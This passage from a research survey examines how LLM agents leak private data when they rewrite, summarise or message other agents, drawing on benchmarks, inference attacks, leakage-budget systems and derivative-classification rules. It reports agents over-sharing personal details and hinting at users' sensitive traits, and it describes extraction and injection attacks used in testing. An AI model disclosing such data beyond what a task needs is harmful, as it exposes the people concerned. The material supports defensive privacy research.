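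### Doctors' summaries and what the detector missed

Hughes and colleagues had two doctors each write private summaries of half of a set of 74 hospital records, to find out how well a careful person can do. The table compares the true positive rates (%) for the doctors and three models on these records.

| Writer | Dates | Gender | Locations | Names | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
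| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.0 | 16.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 8.0 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.0 | 26.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The doctors revealed only gender, through pronouns. GPT-4o matched them on names, dates and race but repeated many more locations. (The paper's text also reports that GPT-4o leaked names, but the table lists zero.) There were only two doctors, and they knew the exercise was about privacy. Their summaries still show that medical summaries can leave out names and places, so the models' leaks of these details can't be blamed on the nature of the task.

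Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect leaks automatically, but human readers found that such a detector can overlook pronouns and family history. "She presented with sudden-onset severe headache" gives the patient's gender, but neither GPT-4o nor Presidio, a widely used tool for finding personal data, flagged the pronoun. GPT-4o missed it despite instructions to count "he" and "she". Another summary described a retired engineer living with a spouse, whose mother had had a serious infection and whose father had heart failure. It contained no name, date or place. One reader thought the parents' illnesses could help someone identify the family, but another disagreed that this was a leak.

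The detector may also have overcounted leaks. Human readers compared DeepSeek-Chat's summaries of 100 documents with those of the fine-tuned larger Llama. They found identifying details from the source in only five of the 100 pairs, all in Llama's summaries. The automatic detector, however, had flagged at least 21 per cent of DeepSeek-Chat's summaries under every method. The study does not reconcile the two results, so its leaked documents ratios are more reliable for comparing methods than for predicting how many summaries would expose someone.

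In 13 of the 100 pairs, readers found personal details that were not in the source. The "engineer" in the Leeds summary may be such an error. An invented detail can lead the recipient to the wrong person, even though it discloses nothing from the source.

### Messages between agents

Hughes and colleagues studied texts that users ask for, but agents also write to other agents while they work, and users rarely see those messages. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned an appointment confirmation with no sensitive details, but had included the patient's complete medical record in a message asking a second agent to verify the appointment.

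Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each has a "vault" of private data, typically 29 fields, and an "allowed set" of about three fields that the task requires. Experts in each area chose the allowed fields. In each run, a coordinator agent delegated work to a second agent, and the researchers recorded the final output, the messages between the agents and their shared memory. They ran the scenarios on five models and obtained 4,979 usable traces, or records of complete runs.

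The definition of a leak is strict:

A leak occurs when the similarity between any channel's content and a vault field outside the allowed set exceeds a fixed threshold.

The detector first looks for planted marker strings, then for recognisable formats such as card numbers, and finally has a language model judge whether the text conveys the sensitive information in other words. In a room-booking scenario, the agent would be allowed to share only the date, duration and number of seats. A message that mentioned the Leeds job cuts would be a leak even if the second agent belonged to the same company and nobody else read it.

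The table gives the percentage of runs in which at least one leak occurred in each place.

| Model | Final output | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 26.9 | 67.8 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| All runs | 27.2 | 68.8 |

In 41.7 per cent of all runs, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. A company that checked only final outputs would have missed these runs, which make up about 60 per cent of the runs that leaked anywhere. Final outputs leaked less often with two agents than with one, for which the rate was 43.2 per cent, but the second agent added another place where data could leak.

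Half of the scenarios included an attack, such as malicious instructions in a document, but agents' messages also leaked in 69.3 per cent of the runs without one, so attacks do not explain the high rate. A smaller test of four common agent frameworks, also without attacks, found rates of only 28 to 35 per cent. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute that difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but the 69.3 per cent figure contradicts this explanation. The rate evidently depends on how the system and the tasks are set up, so the 68.8 per cent figure would not apply to every pair of agents.

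A hospital would not usually regard it as a breach if one part of its scheduling software sent a record to another. Two agents in one system may likewise both be entitled to the data they exchange, so one could object that passing it between them discloses nothing. El Yagoubi and colleagues answer this objection by distinguishing three situations. In the first, an agent shares more than the task needs, which breaks a policy of data minimisation even if no outsider sees the data. In the second, the extra copies increase the risk that a compromised agent or an insecure log will expose the data later. Someone without authorisation obtains the data only in the third. They say their benchmark mainly measures the first situation and the conditions for the second, and they accept that a company with trusted agents and secure logs may decide to tolerate the first.

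The reply is fair, but it limits what the figure can show about declassification. If the second agent is already allowed to read the record, sending it the record does not disclose anything to a new reader. The Leeds case is different because the booking agent is not allowed to open the memo. *AgentLeak* evaluates each message by what the task needs, not by what the receiving agent is allowed to read, so its figure includes both kinds of cases.

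The benchmark also counts data that an agent copies unchanged into a message, so the 68.8 per cent is not a rate for rewrites alone. The best evidence about rewriting is a breakdown of 226 detected leaks by the method that caught them. Searches for planted markers caught 18, and searches for recognisable formats caught 24. The remaining 184, or about 82 per cent, needed the language-model judge because the agent had put the information in other words, for example by writing that a balance "exceeds $50,000" instead of giving the amount. A filter that searches for exact values would have missed these. The sample is small compared with the thousands of runs that leaked, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

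Ordinary protections did little to stop leaks inside the system. In a separate set of attack-free tests, a filter on final outputs cut leaks in those outputs from 48 to 1 per cent but left the internal rate at 31 per cent because it did not check internal messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that masked any fields in messages and memory that were outside the allowed set. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, but task completion fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent.

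### Does it matter that the recipient is an agent?

Agents' messages might leak more because they have a different purpose from final outputs, or because models are less careful when writing to software. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a second study by the same team, separated these explanations. It gave four models the same private data, data policy and requests, and changed only the description of the recipient and the format of the answer. The recipient was described as either a person using a secure portal or an automated AI agent, and the answer was either ordinary text or JSON, a format that puts data into named fields. The 222 scenarios produced 3,464 responses, and the table gives the percentage that leaked.

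| Recipient | Ordinary text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| AI agent | 94.8 | 83.1 |

Calling the recipient an agent raised the leakage rate by 11.5 percentage points in ordinary text but made almost no difference in JSON. The rates are high because the requests asked for private data directly or tried to extract it indirectly. With ordinary requests, the researchers found leakage of 12 per cent. The experiment is therefore useful for comparing recipients but provides little evidence of how often a working agent leaks.

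A follow-up test with GPT-4o on 100 scenarios added a third recipient, a human software engineer working on a data-processing task. GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to the ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. Both increases over the ordinary user were statistically significant, but the difference between the engineer and the agent was not. GPT-4o may thus have been responding more to a technical setting than to the absence of a person.

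The effect is also not established for every model. Llama-3.3 70B had the largest increase in the main experiment, 23 points, but showed no significant effect in the follow-up. Mistral Large already leaked in 94 per cent of responses to people, which left little room for an increase. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that models learn caution in conversations with people because safety training uses those conversations. They found some support for this in a small Llama model, which revealed a social security number to a person when one internal component was switched off. They call this result preliminary, and the effect itself is least certain in the Llama family.

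A test in which the Leeds agent writes to a human colleague may therefore underestimate how much it would tell the booking agent. A company should run the test with the real recipient's description in the prompt.

### Newer models with and without a policy

The experiments so far used models from 2024 or early 2025. Two benchmarks from 2026 cover newer ones, though neither includes models released since the summer.

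*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the Leeds situation. It tests nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 2,150 office tasks that require several software tools. A medical task might involve registering a patient, taking payment, arranging a prescription and handing the case over to an administrative team. For each private detail, the benchmark records which tools need it. The payment tool, for instance, needs the last digits of the patient's card but not the symptoms. There is no attacker, and the agents do not see the list of what each tool needs.

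The main measure is the over-disclosure rate, which is how often an agent sent a tool a detail the tool did not need, as a percentage of the occasions on which it could have done so. On the 1,150 tasks that the researchers wrote, the rate was 18.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 18.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 16.5 per cent, and GLM 5.1 the highest, 28.6 per cent. The models' success scores on the tasks were between 92 and 98 out of 100. On 1,000 tasks adapted from other benchmarks, the over-disclosure rates were lower, from 10.2 to 18.8 per cent.

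The leaks were concentrated where agents write prose. The leak rate was 51.4 per cent for support tickets and 34.8 per cent for handovers to another team. More than 80 per cent of the messages, descriptions and work notes that agents filled in contained at least one detail the recipient did not need. In one medical task, GPT-5.5 respected the limits during the early steps but then wrote a summary for the administrative team that included the patient's name, phone number, symptom, department, insurance type and card digits. The team needed only the case's status, priority and next action.

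These count as rewrites here because the agent restates what it has read for someone with a different job. The results depend on a strict view of what the recipient needs. Hu and colleagues marked details as unnecessary in doubtful cases, but a real administrative team might well expect the patient's name. Their judgements were at least reproducible, since two people who independently relabelled a tenth of the cases agreed on 93 per cent of the labels. More importantly, nobody had told the agents the rules, so the benchmark measures what models disclose by default.

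The results are very different when the model has a policy. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models a private document, a task and explicit rules about what to withhold. A second model then tried to extract the information needed for the task and the protected details. Some policies named the protected fields, while others described a category or allowed only a vaguer version, such as a country but not a city. The attacks ranged from a direct request to a conversation over several turns. Across 7,852 samples, leading models such as GPT-5.4 withheld more than 99 per cent of the protected details. Small models did much worse, and SmolLM3-3B disclosed more than half. The most effective attack on average was a series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

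The contrast also appears within one model. Llama-3.3 70B leaked in messages to another agent in 67.8 per cent of the *AgentLeak* runs, where it had no detailed policy. In *POLAR-Bench* it withheld about 98 per cent of protected details, but shared only three quarters of what the task required. The figures are not directly comparable, because *AgentLeak* counts runs with any leak and *POLAR-Bench* counts individual details. Even so, they suggest that much of the leakage comes from models not being told what to withhold.

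That conclusion needs qualifying because Zheng and colleagues' program searches the conversation for protected values by matching text, and they acknowledge that it misses paraphrased disclosures. If the memo's protected values were "37 of 120" and "medical leave until June", the program would count a reply with "31 per cent" and "long leave" as withholding both. The 99 per cent therefore applies to verbatim disclosure and may be too favourable for paraphrases. In *AgentLeak*, reworded information made up most of the leaks in the breakdown.

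A language model can also include personal data in a rewrite despite an instruction to omit it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines Clio, a system in which a language model writes short extracts from users' chats before grouping similar ones. The model was told to exclude personally identifiable information, but the extracts still contained ages, genders, symptoms and diseases.

### Translation and exact figures

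None of these studies measures how much protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient through a translation. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage* (2026) instead examines how to hide private words from an outside translation service. In the Leeds case, the translator would be the privileged agent, which is allowed to know the secret, and the secret would leak through the finished German text. The paper's test data, with private words marked by hand, could be a starting point for measuring such leaks. However, the paper acknowledges that defining privacy by named entities is too simple, and a test that looked only for names and places would miss the job cuts.

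A faithful translation should preserve nearly every fact, for reasons that follow from delimited release. Measurement would still be useful, because an agent translating for a particular recipient may shorten the text or omit parts, and the theory doesn't predict how often this happens.

The studies also don't measure how often exact figures survive in summaries. Hughes and colleagues count dates but not amounts of money or numbers of staff. Hu and colleagues report an over-disclosure rate of 25.5 per cent for financial details, but don't separate amounts from other financial information. None of them measures how often a model converts a figure into another form, as the Leeds agent did when it turned 37 of 120 into 31 per cent. To find converted figures, a detector would have to do the arithmetic as well as compare the words.

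## What a recipient can work out from a text without names

A detector that searches for names, dates and amounts would find little to remove from the Leeds summary. But a recipient who can look up the size of the site can recover the two exact counts that the percentage replaced, even though the percentage looks harmless without them.

### From a percentage to a headcount

Suppose the company has only one site in the north, and its website says that 120 people work there. A figure of 31 per cent, rounded to the nearest whole number, could be anything from 30.5 up to 31.5 per cent. For a staff of 120, that is between 36.6 and 37.8 people, so the exact number must be 37.

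If the agent had written "about 30 per cent", rounding to the nearest ten, the true figure could have been anything from 25 up to 35 per cent, which leaves 12 possible values, from 30 to 41 people. The recipient would know that the cuts were large but not how many people would go. The same rounding gives no protection at a site with ten employees, where "about 30 per cent" can only mean three people. A rule such as "round all percentages to the nearest ten" therefore can't be judged without knowing the size of the group.

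The engineer on long leave can be identified in a similar way. Many employees are engineers, many work at Leeds and several may be on leave, but a staff directory and a shared calendar might show only one person who fits all three descriptions.

### Measuring the gain in bits

*Min-entropy leakage* measures how much a text improves the recipient's best single guess:

> leakage = log₂ (highest probability of any value after reading ÷ highest probability of any value before reading)

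Each bit a text releases doubles the chance that the recipient's best guess is right. If all 121 counts from 0 to 120 are equally likely beforehand, that chance is 1 in 121. After the recipient reads "31 per cent", the best guess is certain to be right, so the text releases log₂ 121, or 6.92 bits. After "about 30 per cent", the chance is 1 in 12, so the text releases log₂ (121 ÷ 12), or 3.33 bits.

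This version applies to a single text, and *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) uses it to limit what agents give away. An older version averages the chance of a right guess over all the texts the agent might have sent. Rounding to whole percentages sorts the 121 counts into 101 groups, which gives log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. Rounding to tens makes 11 groups and gives 3.46 bits. The average helps when choosing a rounding rule in advance, but it can hide individual texts that release more. If only three people were leaving, rounding to tens would produce "about 0 per cent", which leaves six possible counts and releases 4.33 bits.

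The measure also depends heavily on what the recipient believed before. Suppose the booking agent had been 90 per cent sure that nobody would lose their job and had thought every other count equally unlikely. Reading "31 per cent" would raise the highest probability it gave any count from 0.9 to 1, a leakage of only 0.15 bits. Reading "about 30 per cent" would lower the highest probability from 0.9 to 1 in 12, a leakage of minus 3.43 bits. The leakage would be negative because the agent had become less sure of the exact number, even though it had learned about the redundancies.

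Bits also don't measure harm. If yes and no are equally likely, the answer to "Will Leeds cut any jobs?" carries one bit, the same as the answer to "Is the canteen open on Friday?" Whether there will be any cuts probably matters more to the staff than the exact number. Under this measure, a guess of 36 is also just wrong when the answer is 37. Alvim and colleagues addressed such problems in 2012 with *gain functions*, which assign a value to each combination of guess and truth. These can give credit for a near miss or extra weight to a damaging fact, but someone has to choose the values.

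### Guessing traits and finding people

A recipient can work out a number with arithmetic, but many other derived facts depend on general knowledge. *Attribute inference* means working out a personal trait from text that does not state it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models do this. It concluded that models could infer personal data on a previously impossible scale, and that anonymising the text did not effectively prevent it.

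*Re-identification* means linking an anonymous text to a particular person. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how often this works on cleaned text. They used real ChatGPT conversations and patient descriptions from medical exam questions. Their simulated attacker knew three facts about a person, worded differently from the original, and searched the cleaned records for the best match. A language model then compared that record with the original, claim by claim, to measure how much information had survived.

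The table gives the results in per cent. "Linked" is how often the attacker found the right record, and "recovered" is how much of the original information the chosen record revealed.

| Treatment | Patients: linked | Patients: recovered | Chats: linked | Chats: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 85 | 97 | 85 |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal data | 79 | 74 | 82 | 74 |
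| GPT-4o removes personal details, then paraphrases | 70 | 67 | 74 | 62 |
| Detection and blurring of revealing phrases | 55 | 45 | 82 | 71 |
| GPT-4o repeatedly guesses traits and removes the clues | 54 | 47 | 65 | 54 |

The third row is closest to an agent's rewrite. Paraphrasing made the patient texts quite different from the originals by a standard measure of shared wording, but the attacker still found the right patient 70 per cent of the time. The success rate was 61 per cent when the attacker knew the first three facts in a record, which often included age, sex and main complaint, and 80 per cent when it knew the last three, typically details such as laboratory results. Xin and colleagues suggest that models are better at removing details that people usually think of as personal.

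The percentages of claims recovered cover every claim in a record, including a normal chest examination, so they do not measure sensitive information alone. An attacker must also already know something about the person. Colleagues usually do, so the result matters inside a company. The result also lends some support to the view of the reader in Hughes and colleagues' study who thought that a patient's family history could identify the family.

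### What current models imply

Newer models are much better at not naming a secret. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they also avoid hinting at it. Each of five models acted as a personal assistant with a memory of the user's background and habits. For each test, the researchers added three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message about a hotel, flight, meal or meeting. Another model read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the user's private traits.

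A reader might guess "vegetarian" or "Jewish" from other things in the memory, or by luck. The researchers therefore repeated every test without the sensitive records and subtracted the result:

> inferential leakage = rate of correct guesses with the sensitive records − rate of correct guesses without them

The test excluded cases where the task required the trait. The assistant wrote five replies for each remaining case, and the case counted as a leak if any reply revealed the trait. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a reply named the trait and the percentage in which the reader could infer it. The privacy prompt told the assistant not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

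| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0 | 55.7 | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 |

The privacy prompt nearly eliminated explicit mentions in three models, but readers could still infer the trait in about a sixth to a quarter of cases. Most of the clues came from helpful additions nobody had asked for. An assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes requested a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. Asking whether the room had a refrigerator would have been enough. Similarly, the Leeds agent could hint at redundancies without mentioning them by asking for a soundproof room away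 from the production line, with a seat for the union representative.

Deleting the secret's name from the source hardly reduced leakage. When the researchers removed words such as "diabetes" from the records but kept mentions of insulin and glucose monitors, GPT-6.1 Sol's leakage under the privacy prompt fell from 21.0 to 20.6 per cent, counting only the reader's first guess. More reasoning did not reliably reduce leakage either. With the same prompt and measure, the rate was 24.8 per cent at low reasoning effort, 21.0 at medium and 23.9 at high.

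The reading model behind these figures was instructed to look for private traits, which an ordinary hotel clerk would not do. A reply counted as naming a trait only if it contained a word from a short list. "Carrying insulin" and "keep kosher" were not on the list, so they counted as clues, although most people would say they reveal the trait outright. Some of the gap between the two kinds of leak therefore comes from the word list, and the recipient learns the trait in either case.

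A fixed list causes a similar problem in training. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained a small model to protect its user's interests. An opponent read each reply and tried to work out the protected facts, and a judge penalised whatever the opponent could recover. In a second version, the judge only compared the reply with a fixed list of protected items. Leakage rose from 19.04 to 41.63 per cent, and the model became less useful. It had learned to avoid the wording that the judge penalised, but its replies still gave readers enough to infer the facts.

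### Harmless messages that add up

These experiments test replies one at a time, but a recipient who gets several can combine them. Suppose an agent summarises a team's pay for a manager who may see averages but not individual salaries. In March it reports that the ten members earn an average of 60,000. In April, after one person has left and nobody else's pay has changed, it reports an average of 58,000 for the remaining nine. The totals are 600,000 and 522,000, so the person who left earned 78,000.

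Sabelfeld and Myers allow releases like these two averages with an escape hatch. Anyone who approves both has also approved the release of the leaver's salary, because it can be calculated from the two figures.

Denning and other researchers studied this problem in the 1970s in statistical databases, which answer questions about groups but not about individuals. Refusing questions about very small groups doesn't solve it, because groups of ten and nine people may both be large enough to be allowed, and the user can subtract one answer from the other to learn about the tenth person.

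In government secrecy, the corresponding problem is called *compilation*, where items that are harmless separately become sensitive together. Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led a Pentagon task force on generative AI, described it in 2024 in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*. Lugo said that several unclassified details about a unit's operations can together show where it will be and when. Lugo said the problem already existed and that language models could increase its speed and scale, but doubted whether anyone could trust a model's conclusions to be real.

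Labels alone do not solve compilation, because a text that combines two public sources is still labelled public. An agent can also do the compiling itself. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six agents tasks in which no single tool result revealed a sensitive conclusion but the results together did. The agents disclosed the conclusion in 88.6 per cent of cases on average. The researchers designed every task to contain such a conclusion, so the rate in ordinary work would be lower.

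A series of messages can reveal a secret even when each contains only a number. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) considers an observer who sees every offer a buyer's agent makes and the pauses between them. The observer trains a model on records of past negotiations to estimate the most the buyer would pay. The agent never has to mention this maximum, because the pattern of its offers depends on it.

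### Keeping an account of what has leaked

To control how much information accumulates across messages, a system has to record what each recipient already knows. Suppose the Leeds agent tells the booking agent that "about 30 per cent" of staff will go, and later asks for three briefings for groups of 12 or 13. The first message narrows the number of people to between 30 and 41, and the second, on its own, narrows it to between 36 and 39. Measured separately, they release 3.33 and 4.92 bits, which add up to 8.25 bits, more than it would take to reveal the exact number. But the second range lies inside the first, so together the messages release only 4.92 bits, of which the second added 1.59.

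For the salaries, adding separate measurements would cause the opposite error, giving a total that is far too low. Neither average alone reveals much about the leaver's pay, but the two together reveal it exactly. A correct total has to include what each new message reveals when combined with the earlier ones.

Xie and Li built OCELOT to do this while an agent is working. It intercepts each outgoing message, and a language model marks the sensitive parts and proposes what to do with each. The options are to keep the part, make it vaguer, replace it with a fixed template, mask it or delete it. Ordinary code then looks up the cost of the proposal in bits and allows the message only if the total stays within the budget, *B*:

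> cost₁ + cost₂ + … + costₖ ≤ *B*

To set how much of the budget each disclosure uses, the researchers had language models guess secrets from altered texts and measured how much each altered text still helped them. OCELOT doubles that amount for recipients that are honest but curious, and quadruples it for hostile ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, a traveller's name uses 1.2 bits and a date of birth 1.4, from a budget of 4. Sending both to an airline that needs them uses 2.6 bits. Sending the name to a curious travel broker as well would use another 2.4 and exceed the budget, so OCELOT would have to withhold the name from the broker or make it vaguer.

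Paraphrase is not among the options. Xie and Li argue that a paraphrase either keeps the meaning the task needs, and the leak with it, or loses that meaning and fails the task. They are right when the task needs the sensitive fact itself. Their argument doesn't cover the room booking, where a rewrite could leave out the redundancies and keep the date, but there the deletion provides the protection and the new wording adds none.

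In tests of OCELOT on tasks of up to 50 steps, leakage levelled off at about 1 bit. With filters that judged each message separately, it grew steadily and passed 4 bits between steps 18 and 24. An attacker who combined all the messages with public information guessed the secret on the first try 4.2 per cent of the time with OCELOT, 9.7 per cent with CaMeL, which blocks flows outright, and 52.6 and 48.1 per cent with two of the per-message filters. But CaMeL completed only 62.3 per cent of tasks on the main benchmark, compared with 91.3 per cent for OCELOT. The researchers had to adapt some of the rival systems to their tests, so the comparison is less certain than it looks.

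OCELOT stayed within its budget in all 22,585 runs because of the way it adds up its leakage estimates. The accuracy of those estimates has to be tested empirically. Measured leakage stayed within the estimate in 96.6 per cent of cases for the models used to set the estimates, and in 92.1 per cent for stronger models. The same text therefore reveals more to a stronger model, and the estimates will need updating as models improve. The budget also covers only one task, so if the agent reported the two salary averages in separate tasks, each would start with a new budget. Xu and colleagues also propose a cumulative limit, as part of their controls on what agents share.

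Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study leakage along a chain of agents. Each agent *i* has its own secret, *S*ᵢ, and passes an output, *O*ᵢ, to the next. They measure leakage by *mutual information*, written I(*O*; *S*), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the secret from seeing the output. If each agent's output reveals at most εᵢ about its own secret, and the secrets are independent of each other, they prove that the final output of *n* agents satisfies:

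> I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ

With five agents and the same limit ε for each, the bound is 31ε. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage can grow exponentially along the chain and that early agents matter most. But this is only an upper limit, and their own assumptions give a much lower one:

> I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) = I(*O*ₙ; *S*ₙ) + I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ₋₁ | *S*ₙ) ≤ εₙ + I(*O*ₙ₋₁; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ₋₁)

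The equality is a standard rule for splitting mutual information, and the inequality uses a step from their proof. Applying the same argument to each earlier agent gives ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ, or 5ε for five agents. Small leaks still add up, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to double at each step. The assumption of independent secrets excludes cases like the salaries, where two releases concern the same people.

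Asif and Amiri tested chains of two to five small open models. In one set of medical tests, average leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Training that penalised leakage reduced these figures to 0.06 and 0.14, while the success rate on ordinary questions fell by six percentage points. Asif and Amiri take the rise as confirmation that leakage compounds, but the figure averages what each agent revealed about its own secret. It shows that individual agents leaked more in longer chains, not how much information about all the secrets reached the end of the chain.

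*AgentCIScope* (2026) found only a weak relationship between the number of steps a single agent took on a task and the number of private details it disclosed. This is consistent with OCELOT's result, because *AgentCIScope* measured what the agent disclosed, not what a recipient could infer by combining those details. It suggests that an agent's choices about what to share matter more than the length of the task.

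### Background knowledge that nobody can list

All these measurements depend on assumptions about what the recipient knows, and a company can never be sure what that is. The headcount might be on a website, in an old newsletter or in someone's memory. Even "a room for eight, Tuesday from two to four" could reveal the closure to someone who knows that those eight managers last met before the Hull site shut. No text would count as safe if "safe" meant that nobody could infer anything from it.

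*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) similarly argues that no specification can list all the private information to remove from a text, because whether a passage is private depends on context outside it. A cautious enough attempt might delete almost all of the text. Xie and Li also accept that no defence can provably limit what a recipient with arbitrary background knowledge and unlimited computing power could infer.

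One reply is to measure only what the text adds, as Huang and colleagues do by subtracting the guesses a reader makes without the sensitive records. Xu and colleagues, who also measure the gain from the messages, found that redaction reduced an attacker's advantage but did not remove it. Under this approach, the sender is responsible only for how its text changes the reader's guesses. The weakness is that the simulated reader has general knowledge but lacks what, for example, someone who sits next to Anna Reyes would know.

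A company can better judge what a recipient can work out when the recipient is software, because it knows which files and tools that software can use. For example, it can test the Leeds summary on a model with the same directory, calendars and web access as the booking agent. Xin and colleagues describe their attack as giving a lower bound on leakage, since a better-informed attacker might succeed where it fails. A company can therefore reject a text if such a test succeeds in inferring sensitive information, but it can't certify the text as safe if the test fails.

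Another option is to return to noninterference, which makes no assumptions about the reader. If the agent would have sent the same message whether 12 or 37 people were leaving, the recipient cannot use that message to tell the two cases apart, whatever else they know. Differential privacy relaxes this requirement by letting the probability of each message differ slightly between cases. The room request can meet the strict requirement for the number of job losses, but a useful summary of the closure plan cannot.

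## Which label a rewrite should carry

A company can't list everything a recipient might infer from a text, so it needs a default label for rewrites that nobody has checked. Long before language models existed, the US government decided that its own staff should keep a rewrite at the classification level of its source until someone with the authority to lower it does so.

### The rule for human writers

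*Derivative classification* (1982), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that covers the US Securities and Exchange Commission, requires a document that paraphrases, restates or summarises classified information to carry the same classification level as its source. The same applies to a document that incorporates the information "in new form", which would include a translation. A writer who thinks the rewording justifies a lower level, or none, must consult an official with the authority to downgrade the information before marking the document. *Use of derivative classification*, a section of the same code for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, imposes the same duty. It adds that people who only reproduce, extract or summarise classified information don't need the authority to classify. Their classification is called derivative because they are applying someone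 else's decision to a new document.

The current general regulation for executive agencies, *Classified National Security Information* (2010), leads to the same result, though its section on derivative classification does not mention paraphrases or summaries. The writer copies the markings from the source, gives the document the highest level of any information in it, and keeps it classified for the longest period that any source requires. The document must also list its sources and identify the person who marked it. Information declassified without proper authority legally remains classified, and the agency must restore its markings.

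Under these rules, the Leeds summary would have the same level as the memo. A writer who replaced "37 of 120" with "31 per cent" could ask the HR director and occupational health to approve a lower level, but could not choose one without their approval.

When people write a document, its classification depends on what it contains, not on everything the writer has read. An analyst who has read secret reports can still write an unclassified note about the canteen. Agencies also mark each paragraph separately, so a writer who takes one unclassified paragraph from a secret report carries over only that paragraph's marking. This works because people can usually tell which passages they used.

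It is much harder to tell which passages a language model used. The closest case in the general regulation is a page generated from a database, where the classification level depends on the query. If the system can determine the actual level, the page displays it. Otherwise, the page gets the highest level of anything in the database, with a warning not to use the page as a source for marking other documents.

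The highest level among the sources is only the minimum for the rewrite's label. If compiling the sources reveals something new and sensitive, the regulation requires the writer to refer the text to an official who can classify it.

The Information Security Oversight Office, which writes the general regulation, issued a notice on AI in March (ISOO 2026). It covers classified information and other sensitive government information that agencies must control. Staff may not enter either into AI systems that connect to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments not approved for such data. The notice has no specific rule for marking what an approved system writes. ISOO tells agencies to follow the existing regulations, so the rule on derivative documents presumably applies. But that rule requires a document to identify the person who marked it, and there may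 be no such person if an agent writes and sends a summary by itself.

### Inherited labels in office software

Microsoft 365 Copilot applies a similar rule automatically. Organisations label files and emails, for example as "General" or "Confidential", and rank the labels by priority. When Copilot creates content from labelled items, the content inherits the label with the highest priority. According to Microsoft, this label replaces an existing label of lower priority, even one that a user chose by hand, but never one of higher priority. If Copilot can't apply the label, for example because the user isn't allowed to change the destination file's label, it doesn't add the text.

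Taking the label with the highest priority can give a different result from taking the join. Suppose one label restricts files to the personnel department and a higher-ranked label restricts files to the legal department. A summary that combines a file from each would get the legal label, so lawyers could read personnel information that they could not open before. The join would admit only people who belong to both departments. The higher-ranked label is the right one only if everyone who may read files with that label may also read files with the lower one.

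Microsoft also lists cases in which the label is lost. Items do not inherit the label of the team or site that contains them, so a summary of channel messages from a "Confidential" team shows no label. Copilot's chat does not recognise labels on external data that reaches it through plugins and connectors. The label on a meeting invitation covers the agenda but not the date, time or recipients, so the answer to "What meetings do I have on Monday?" is unlabelled, even though the list of invitees alone could suggest a plant closure.

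Text in the chat window is another gap because sensitivity labels do not apply directly to prompts or responses, according to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*. If a user puts a response into an email, the email gets whatever label the user selects or the company's mail policy sets. Microsoft says on the same page that Copilot's replies in Teams follow the label of the meeting or chat, but in more detailed guidance it says that Copilot does not currently recognise those labels. A company that relies on them should test whether Copilot's replies follow them.

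The guidance also describes a problem very similar to the one at Leeds. Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel using the channel's files, messages and meetings. It checks whether the asker has permission to extract text from a file, but not whether the channel's other members do, so it can summarise a document for people who can't open it. Microsoft warns the asker of this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

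In a fault that Microsoft tracked as CW1226324 in January 2026, Copilot summarised labelled email that it should have excluded. The fault concerned what Copilot read rather than the label on its summaries.

### Labels that follow an agent's work

An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces a file or message, and it needs labels for everything in between. Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, tracks two labels. One records who may read a piece of data, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source. In its basic form, the tracking works like this:

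1. A tool, such as a mail reader, returns data with labels. It can label the whole result or each field separately.
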